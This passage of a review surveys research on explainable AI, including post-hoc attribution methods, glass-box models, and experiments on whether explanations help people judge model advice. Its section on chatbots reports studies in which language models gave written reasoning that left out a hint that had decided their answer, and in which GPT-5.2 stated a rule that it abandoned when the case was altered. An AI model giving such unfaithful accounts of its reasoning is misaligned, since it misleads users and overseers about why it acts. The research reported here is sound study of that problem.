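Here sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour that is present, and specificity is the chance of ruling it out when it is absent, both for the least favourable network. Tossing a coin reaches this limit, with 0.5 for each.

Attributions might be much more reliable on a real network than in the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used the attributions to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. They checked these judgments by running the network with the feature moved up and down by as much as 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

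The method they used to find the true answers is also their recommended alternative. If a user wants to know whether a feature matters, she can change it and run the model. For a single feature, n random tries detect an effect of size ε within a distance δ with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. If L is 1, five tries have a 92% chance of detecting a change of 0.01 in the output within a distance of 0.05 (1 − 0.6⁵). Checking ten features in combination takes about 20,000 runs, because an effect may appear only when several of them change together. That is still only a tenth of what KernelSHAP needed for the credit network with 20 features.

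### What a single explanation reveals about the whole model

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask a broader question: how much does an explanation narrow down what the model could be? They begin with a set of functions that the lender's network might be computing. The applicant's estimate of 23% rules out every function that would give her a different number, and the explanation may rule out more. They call the explanation informative if

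R(functions that fit the estimate and the explanation) < R(functions that fit the estimate)

R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a set can match random labels. To calculate it, one draws some borrowers at random, labels each +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, finds the function in the set that matches the labels best, and averages how well it matches over many draws. A set that can match any labels puts no limit on what the network does with other borrowers.

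Suppose the explanation is a gradient showing that, at the applicant's debt of $21,000, her risk is 23% and rises by 1 percentage point for each extra $1,000. If the network could be any smooth function, its slope might change completely one dollar away, and her risk at $20,000 could still be almost anything. But if the lender guarantees that the slope never changes by more than 0.2 points for each $1,000 of debt, the gradient implies that her risk at $20,000 is between 21.9% and 22.1%.

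Günther and colleagues prove similar results for other explanations. SHAP is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, but informative if the depth is limited and the test includes enough borrowers. An ordinary counterfactual is uninformative for very flexible models. It becomes informative if the lender also proves that no smaller change would have worked, because then everyone whose file is closer to the borrower's than the counterfactual is must get the same decision as the borrower.

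Here, an explanation is "uninformative" if it hardly narrows down what the model's function could be, so an uninformative explanation can still be true and useful. If the lender has checked that the applicant would have qualified with a debt of $20,000, she can act on that, but it adds only one known point to a function that could take any value elsewhere. SHAP is uninformative even for additive models if their curves can be arbitrarily jagged, although it reports those models' terms correctly. An explanation can also be perfectly faithful but contain nothing new to the applicant, as with "We refused you because your score was 23%," which she already knew.

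Defenders of post-hoc methods can therefore still make a reasonable case. Shapley values correctly explain how the applicant's estimate came to differ from the average, and a lender can check each counterfactual by running the network. Real networks aren't arbitrary functions, and a lender could measure how quickly its estimates change around each applicant and publish that with the explanation. Günther and colleagues see such additions as a way forward, although they find it hard to imagine that current methods alone would be appropriate under the EU's AI Act. But defenders can't claim that a share of +8 for debt shows that owing less would help.

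### More than one Shapley value

Shapley's proof that there is only one fair way to divide credit among features takes v(S), the value of knowing only the features in S, as given. But v(S) depends on how the method represents a missing feature, and that choice matters most when features are correlated.

Suppose half of all borrowers have missed a payment. The lender sends each of them a reminder letter, and nobody else gets one. The network adds 10 percentage points of risk for a missed payment and ignores the letter, although its data include both. An applicant has missed a payment and received a letter. Here are her Shapley values under three definitions:

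| How the method fills in a missing feature | Missed payment | Reminder letter |
|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | +10 | 0 |
| From a random borrower | +5 | 0 |
| From a borrower who matches her on the known features | +2.5 | +2.5 |

The total is 10 when the method compares her with someone who has never missed a payment, and 5 when it compares her with the average borrower. In the bottom row, the letter gets half the credit because anyone who knows about the letter can infer the missed payment. This split describes the data well, but it would mislead a developer who wants to know which inputs the network uses.

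The middle row relies on people who can't exist, here those who missed a payment but got no letter. Suppose another network ignores missed payments and adds 10 points for a letter. It gives every real borrower the same estimate as the original network, but the middle row's definition now assigns 0 to the missed payment and +5 to the letter. Günther and colleagues use a similar case to show that someone could change a model's SHAP values without changing any prediction for real data. *GRANITE* (2026) also shows that correlated features can make explanations disagree, even about a feature whose effect is linear.

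In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) audited eight definitions on five datasets, one from a real fraud-detection system. For each definition, they trained a network to produce the explanations, so that differences in software wouldn't affect the comparison. Thirty-seven people, including professional fraud analysts, also reviewed cases with and without explanations, for a total of 3,735 reviews. The table shows six of the definitions. Clarity is the odds that a reviewer called the explanation clear, relative to the average explanation, and confidence is the odds of a more confident decision, relative to no explanation.

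| How the method fills in a missing feature | Deletion score (lower is better) | Insertion score (higher is better) | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With zero | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| With the average value | 0.19 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| From random cases | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| From random cases, each feature separately | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| From cases similar to this one | 0.16 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
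| From cases with a chosen model output | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

Filling in zeros got the best deletion score and the worst rating for clarity. Choosing cases by the model's output got the best insertion score, but reviewers found those explanations confusing too, and the explanations changed more than any others when the input changed slightly. The deletion scores are too imprecise to distinguish most of the definitions. None of the eight definitions reliably made the reviewers more accurate, though the margins of error don't rule out modest effects, and several made them more confident. A lender therefore can't assume that the definition with the best benchmark score will suit the people who use it.

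### Correlated features in a glass box

An additive model avoids these choices because it shows the numbers it adds up, but the data can't determine what those numbers should be. Since every borrower with a missed payment has a letter, all these models make identical predictions:

| Model | Points for a missed payment | Points for a letter |
|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | 0 |
| B | +5 | +5 |
| C | 0 | +10 |
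| D | +20 | −10 |

A reader of model D might conclude that reminder letters prevent defaults. But when two features are correlated, the training method affects how much each one contributes to the model's predictions. The lasso, a method for fitting linear models that sets many weights to zero, tends to keep one feature and drop the other. An EBM takes small steps on each feature in turn, so it tends to spread the contribution across both. Neither result is evidence about which feature matters more.

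*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) turns this into a theorem, with a proof checked by computer. When features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, be the same for all equally good models, and put every pair of features in order. The proof is short. If model A relies more on missed payments and model C relies more on letters, a faithful ranking has to put missed payments first for A and letters first for C, so it can't be the same for both. The lender could call the two features tied or report them as a group, but then the ranking wouldn't put them in order.

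The problem is common, even though real features are rarely perfect copies of each other. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models that made the same predictions on 20 datasets, and 76.8% of the pairs differed on at least one of the three most important features. In one case on census data, sex could be among the top three for logistic regression, a glass box, but not for XGBoost. A fairness audit might flag one model and pass the other, even though both made the same prediction and each explanation could be faithful to its own model.

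The terms of a glass-box model aren't causes either. The pneumonia model, for example, scored asthma as protective. If the lender used model C and stopped sending letters, the model's risk estimates would fall, but borrowers would be no more likely to repay.

### Chatbots that explain themselves

A chatbot can explain its own answer in a few sentences, which takes little computation beyond generating the text. The explanation is easy to read, and the user can ask follow-up questions. But the model generates it in the same way as any other text, and a convincing reason may not be the one that produced the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, meaning how persuasive it is, from its faithfulness to what the model does, and warns that fluent explanations can hide a model's reliance on irrelevant patterns.

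Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so a faithful explanation would have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in only 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

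These results show that a model's written reasoning can leave out a factor that decided its answer. They don't show how often ordinary explanations mislead, because the researchers planted the hints that influenced the answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) add in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that such hints sway newer models less often, which leaves fewer cases to measure. They propose testing whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next.

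They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, short descriptions of people and asked for a yes-or-no judgment, such as whether a patient had heart disease. Each model answered and explained its answer. A second model then had to predict the first model's answer for another real case that differed in at most two features, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

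(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the score is 0.10/0.30, or 33%. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so every model's explanations helped on average. Larger models did better within some families, but size made no clear difference among the proprietary models.

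The explanations might have helped only because any sensible reason for one answer helps predict the next. To check, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. Scores fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the score was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. The models do seem to have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack, but explanations from a model that had seen only the question and the answer gave about nine-tenths of the benefit.

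*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that standard tests of faithfulness don't suit chatbots, partly because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. Mayne and colleagues measured the effect of this randomness for two models. Someone who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have scored 78%, while the model's explanations scored 36%, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

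Some explanations did much worse than average, and between 5% and 15% led all five of the predicting models to the wrong answer. The rate was 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. Explanations were most helpful for diabetes cases, with an average score of 43%, and least helpful for moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, with 6%. In one dilemma, four men would die if the car went straight on and four women would die if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, and its explanation was that it avoided intervening when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

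## Whether explanations help users know when to trust a model

If faithful explanations help people judge predictions, seeing a glass-box model should help too. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018).

### Showing people the formula

Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that computed a weighted sum, adding, for example, $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either the whole formula or only the prediction, which made four groups. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and, with one exception, the same predictions, so differences in behaviour came from the presentation. A fifth group had no model.

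In the first experiment, 1,250 people considered 12 apartments. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions best, while those who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, even compared with people who saw no formula.

Understanding the model didn't help people use it better. On the ten ordinary apartments, people shown the two-feature formula followed the model's predictions no more closely than people shown an eight-feature black box. Both groups would have made better estimates by following the model more closely, because it was more accurate than they were.

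The last two apartments tested whether people could catch a mistake. Both had one bedroom, but one had two bathrooms and the other had three. The model didn't account for how many bathrooms a one-bedroom apartment can use, so the two extra bathrooms in the second apartment added $700,000 to its predicted price. People who could see the formula corrected this prediction less than people who couldn't. For the two-bathroom apartment, people without a model came closest to the real sale price, and people who saw a formula were less accurate than people who saw a black box.

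The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, in case New York prices had confused people. The pattern was the same.

### Information overload

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had given people too much to read, so that they overlooked the odd number of bathrooms. Their third experiment, with 1,000 people, provided a first hint. This time participants priced all 12 apartments before they heard about any model, and revised their estimates afterwards. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the prediction:

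weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has given the prediction a weight of 0.5. People gave about the same weight to the two-feature formula as to the eight-feature black box. Those who saw a formula were no longer worse at correcting the model's mistakes, perhaps because they had already looked closely at each apartment.

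Another possible reason is that people anchored on their own guesses. In the first two experiments, they gave their final estimate with their guess at the model's prediction still on the screen, and those who understood the model had guessed high. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, therefore dropped the guessing step. It also showed half the participants a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who got no warning, those who saw the formula again corrected the model less than those who did not. With the warning, both groups corrected more, and the difference between them was no longer significant.

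So anchoring can't fully explain the results. They are consistent with information overload but don't prove it, because the warning also included an instruction to take the unusual layout into account. That instruction could have changed the answers of people who had noticed the third bathroom but assumed that the formula accounted for it properly.

All the participants were members of the public, and the model had one particular fault. Loan officers who use the same points table every day might do better. The researchers found the formula very useful because it showed them which apartments the model would get wrong. Caruana and colleagues benefited from their pneumonia model in the same way. A user judging a single case has a different task, and the formula may distract her from it.

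### What explanations add on average

Most experiments test post-hoc explanations of black boxes. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from 27 articles, all of which measured the share of decisions people got right.

Because some tasks are harder than others, Haag converted each result into a standardised difference called Hedges' g:

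g = (average score with explanations − average score without) / standard deviation of the scores

A small correction keeps studies with few participants from overstating the effect. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a g of 0.52 means an improvement of about 8 points.

| Comparison | g | Improvement if the standard deviation is 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations, compared with no help | 0.52 | 7.8 points |
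| AI with explanations, compared with AI alone | 0.09 | 1.4 points |
| The same, studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | 0.8 points |
| The same, studies with some concerns | 0.11 | 1.7 points |
| The same, studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 4.2 points |

Nearly all the benefit came from the predictions. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.09 means a randomly chosen person who saw explanations would outscore a randomly chosen person who saw only predictions about 53% of the time.

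Even that benefit may be overstated, because the weaker studies, such as those that didn't say how they assigned people to groups, reported larger benefits. In the studies with a low risk of bias, the benefit was too small to distinguish from zero. The benefit also did not differ significantly between feature attributions (g = 0.11), similar examples (g = 0.07) and counterfactuals (g = −0.02).

These figures measure task performance, not trust calibration. People can perform better without getting better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and an explanation makes people 5 percentage points more likely to accept its predictions, whether right or wrong. They will accept four more correct predictions and one more incorrect one, so their score will rise by three points even though the explanation has only made them more compliant.

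### Confidence scores compared with explanations

To measure calibration, experimenters must check whether people rely on a model more when it is more likely to be right. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) did this in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* by asking people to guess from eight facts whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The model was correct about 84% of the time.

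In the first experiment, half of the 72 participants also saw a confidence score, which was the number of times out of ten that the model was correct for similar people. Some participants saw the model's prediction before they decided. Others had to choose whether to let the model decide without seeing its prediction, which is a stricter test of trust.

As intended, people trusted the model more when its confidence score was higher, even when they had to hand over the decision without seeing its prediction. But their decisions didn't become more accurate. From a low score, a loan officer can learn that the network may be wrong about an applicant, but not what the right answer is. If she and the network each get only 60% of the doubtful cases right, she gains nothing by overruling it. To do better, she has to know something that the network doesn't.

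The second experiment tested explanations of single predictions. In theory these could also show when a model is uncertain, because no feature may stand out in such cases. Zhang and colleagues found no noticeable effect on calibration. A confidence score shows uncertainty directly, while readers have to infer it from the bars in a feature-attribution chart.

Confidence scores have had mixed results. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a study in which they had little effect on trust, while the model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed mattered more. It also describes research in which decisions made by people and models together improved when the model appeared more confident than it should have been. An inflated score can raise people's accuracy if they are otherwise too reluctant to follow good advice.

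Simple numbers can also help people compare whole models. Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, asked 196 people about two programs that read handwritten digits. One scored 99% on one test but 80% on another, which suggests that it had memorised examples. The other scored 95% and 90%, and people rightly trusted it more. About half the participants also saw a map of where a program was uncertain, with sample images. They rightly trusted the more reliable of two other programs. But they were no more satisfied with the map than the other group was with plain percentages, and they didn't trust it more either. Some found the map's colours confusing.

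### When the model is biased

An explanation would be especially valuable if it warned users when a model relied on the wrong things. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised trial published in the medical journal JAMA. They gave 457 American clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing problems. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate.

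| The clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Predictions from a standard model | +2.9 |
| The same, with explanations | +4.4 |
| Predictions from a biased model | −11.3 |
| The same, with explanations | −9.1 |

The biased models relied on misleading signs, such as the patient's age. The explanations were heat maps on chest X-rays, and for the biased models they highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. Clinicians who noticed this could have ignored the prediction, but the maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased predictions. That improvement was within the margin of error, which ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The result supports Ghassemi and colleagues' worry that such maps won't protect patients from a faulty model, at least when doctors have had little practice in reading them.

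### Explanations that people can check

Explanations may not help users because checking them takes too much effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) suggests that people weigh doing the task themselves, checking the AI's answer, or accepting it unchecked. In many earlier experiments, checking an explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, if the task is to answer a question about a passage, a user who checks the explanation against the passage still has to read the passage, so the explanation saves her little effort.

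Across five studies, 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI that suggested exits. In easy mazes, explanations didn't reduce how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers. In harder mazes, people who saw explanations accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's choice. Explanations that were easier to follow helped more. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they were paid more for a right one.

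People can use explanations to catch mistakes, but mazes are unusually well suited to this because anyone can follow a proposed route and see whether it runs into a wall. A loan officer who sees a share of +8 for debt has no similar way to check whether debt should count that much.

Newer studies also suggest that the task matters. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) began with puzzles in which people chose the missing picture in a pattern. In one experiment, 27 students answered alone, then after seeing the AI's choice, and again after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the choice. After the explanation, accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%, but their confidence rose, much as it had among Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' fraud reviewers.

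In a second experiment with 100 students, adding a written explanation, a heat map or probabilities to the model's choice did not significantly change accuracy.

The results were quite different for logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Cohen and colleagues divided 80 students into four groups and chose ten questions, six of which the AI had answered correctly.

| The students saw the AI's answer and | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
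|---|---|---|---|
| nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| its probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| an explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| an explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI's own explanations helped students accept its right answers and correct its wrong ones. The students who saw them were the only group that did better than the AI, which was right 60% of the time. This is the clearest case in these experiments of explanations helping people tell good advice from bad, although the students still missed more than half of the AI's mistakes.

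The experiments can't isolate the cause, because the two kinds of task also used different AI models and each group had only 20 students. One possible reason is that the explanation of a logic question is an argument, so a reader can check whether the conclusion follows, though the students could also check the experts' explanations, which helped much less.

The probabilities didn't help with the LSAT questions because the AI often gave wrong answers a probability near 100%. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the model's confidence closely matched how often it was right. A confidence score is useful only if somebody has checked that it matches the model's accuracy.

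### Reasons and sources from language models

A language model usually gives reasons for its answer, whether or not it used them to reach that answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how these reasons affected 308 people answering difficult factual questions with two possible answers. The AI's answer was right half the time and came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

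| The answer came with | People agreed when it was right | People agreed when it was wrong | People's average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made people agree more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones, as calibrated trust requires. Sources reduced agreement with wrong answers less when the AI also gave an explanation.

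The researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong, so the AI's wrong answers often seemed plausible. The sources were also real, relevant and mostly accurate. Chatbots don't always provide sources this good, and people might do worse with links that only look authoritative.

Some explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves, which could alert users to the mistake. According to one, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it listed were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Only three explanations contradicted themselves, and the researchers hadn't planted the contradictions, so something else about those questions may have contributed to the difference. Still, removing such contradictions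 without correcting the answer would be a mistake, because users would have fewer signs that the answer is wrong.

### Deciding first

Asking people to commit to their own answer before they see a model's advice may keep them from accepting the advice too readily. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues reported that this and similar measures, known as cognitive forcing, reduced overreliance. As Vasconcelos and colleagues point out, the measures also made people follow correct advice less often, and people did best with the versions they liked and trusted least.

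A newer experiment, *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite effect on overreliance. In it, 298 people judged whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out, with advice from a simulated AI that was right for 11 of the students. The odds of accepting wrong advice were about 1.6 times as high for participants who made their own decision first. Explanations had no significant effect on overreliance. Participants' final accuracy was 73%, the same as the AI's, so they would have done as well by always accepting its advice.

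The explanations could hardly have exposed a mistake, because for each student a program listed the three facts that best supported the AI's prediction, whether the prediction was right or wrong.

Everyone in the third apartment experiment decided first, so although deciding first had seemed to help, the experiment didn't test its effect. It compared people who saw a formula with people who didn't. Participants also made all 12 estimates before they heard about a model. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on a case were more open to advice about it. A lender would have to test the procedure with its own officers.

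In Spillner and colleagues' study, reported trust correlated at only 0.25 with how often people followed the AI, accounting for about 6% of the variation. Explanations raised reported trust among people who decided first and lowered it among the others.

### Warnings and feedback

Developers can also tell users about a model's weaknesses in advance. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this with 418 British adults and a skin cancer detection model. For each of 15 photographs, everyone saw the model's cancer score, a reliability score and a heat map. Before they started, some saw examples of confident or uncertain predictions. One group also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction.

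People who received that warning rated individual predictions differently from people who had seen no examples. In three of six comparisons, the warning also changed how closely their trust matched the model's performance. It had no reliable effect on their trust in the system as a whole, and calibration did not improve as people saw more cases.

This is unsurprising, because the researchers never told participants which predictions were right. A person who sees 15 predictions without the actual diagnoses learns how the model usually behaves, but not when it fails.

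Many of these experiments may lack feedback. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies from a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Only ten of the studies gave any participants the right answer after each case.

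People who got explanations but no feedback did worse than the better of the human or the model alone (g = −0.31). People who got both did better than that baseline (g = +0.30), though the margin of error for this figure included zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Users may need to see many explanations alongside the true outcomes before they can tell what an explanation looks like when the model is wrong.

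The evidence that feedback makes a difference is only suggestive. The positive figure for explanations with feedback comes from 24 results, compared with 148 for explanations without it. None of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may also have differed in other ways.

Feedback is also harder to provide at work. A loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower defaults, and she never finds out whether the people she refused would have repaid. The lender could instead train her on past loans by showing her the network's estimate and explanation for each one, and then whether the borrower defaulted.

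### What checking costs in time

Haag's meta-analysis leaves out the time people spend on explanations, but some of the experiments recorded it. In Spillner and colleagues' study, people who decided first took 16.4 minutes on average, compared with 13.8 for the others, and relied more on wrong advice.

People used the extra time better in Kim and colleagues' experiment. When an answer came with sources, they took about 11 seconds longer than with the answer alone if it was right and 30 seconds longer if it was wrong, perhaps because they stopped to resolve a conflict. When people opened a source, they spent 2.1 minutes on the question, compared with 1.1 minutes when they had sources but didn't open any. They also got 37.0% of the questions right when the AI was wrong, compared with 24.2%. People chose whether to open sources, so some of that difference may be because more careful participants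 were more likely to open them. Most participants, 189 of the 308, didn't open any.

The time spent reading explanations could cost a lender far more than computing them. KernelSHAP explanations for 100,000 applicants, at about 0.02 seconds each, would take a graphics processor about half an hour. A loan officer who spent one minute reading each explanation would need 1,667 hours, or most of a working year.

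Suppose the network is wrong about 20 of every 100 applicants, and the officer catches 13% of its mistakes by spending a minute checking each applicant. She would catch 2.6 mistakes in 100 minutes, or one every 38 minutes or so. If half the mistakes were among the 20 applicants about whom the network was least confident, she could check only those and catch one about every 15 minutes. A good confidence score could therefore make explanations more worthwhile by showing her which applicants to check.

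Cohen and colleagues calculated from existing answers how well a similar division of labour would have done on the picture puzzles. Their rule accepted the AI's answer when its top probability was much higher than the next one, and otherwise kept the student's answer. It would have been right 69.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% for students who saw the same probabilities. On the LSAT questions, where the AI was often confident and wrong, such a rule could have accepted many of its mistakes.

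### Glass boxes compared with explained black boxes

Hardly any of this research compares the two options a lender has, a glass box and a black box with post-hoc explanations. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues compared a glass box with the same model hidden from view, and gave no post-hoc explanation to the people who saw the black box. Most of the other experiments compare a black box with and without an explanation. Haag asked whether glass boxes and post-hoc explanations have different effects, but most of the studies used post-hoc methods, so answering that question will take more experiments.

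*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) is a rare exception. It tested two glass boxes, a black box explained with SHAP, and a placebo of random numbers that looked like an explanation. The glass boxes were weighted sums, one fitted by the lasso and the other by ridge regression, which keeps all the weights small.

The 796 participants saw explanations of two models that predicted Airbnb prices and had to pick the one that would be more accurate in New York. The right choice was the model trained on New York listings, and the other was trained on Los Angeles listings. One version of the task used 19 numerical features, and the other added eight more, most of them categorical.

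| Explanation | Right choices, 19 features | Right choices, with eight more |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge regression (glass box) | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso (glass box) | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| Black box explained with SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

With 19 features, the glass boxes did slightly better than SHAP, but nobody did much better than a coin toss. With more features, SHAP was clearly ahead and both glass boxes did worse than the placebo. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people who saw the placebo's random numbers chose the model with the smaller error on the listing they were shown, which would have been right six times out of ten in that version. Without the placebo for comparison, SHAP's 69.5% would have looked like a gain of nearly 20 points over guessing, but about 9 is more realistic.

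The experiment doesn't settle whether explanations help loan officers know when to trust a model. Participants chose between models rather than deciding whether to accept a single prediction. They also saw every explanation as the same kind of bar chart, so those with a glass-box model couldn't follow the sum from the features to the price. Being able to follow that sum is the main reason for using a glass-box model.

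A direct test would give one group of officers an EBM's curves and scores, a second group a more accurate network's estimates with feature attributions or counterfactuals, and a third group the same network's estimates with only a confidence score. All three groups would judge the same past applicants, with outcomes known to the researchers, and record a decision before and after seeing the advice. The researchers would have to measure separately how often officers accepted wrong advice, how often they rejected good advice and how long they took, because a difference in any of these might not show up in a single accuracy figure.
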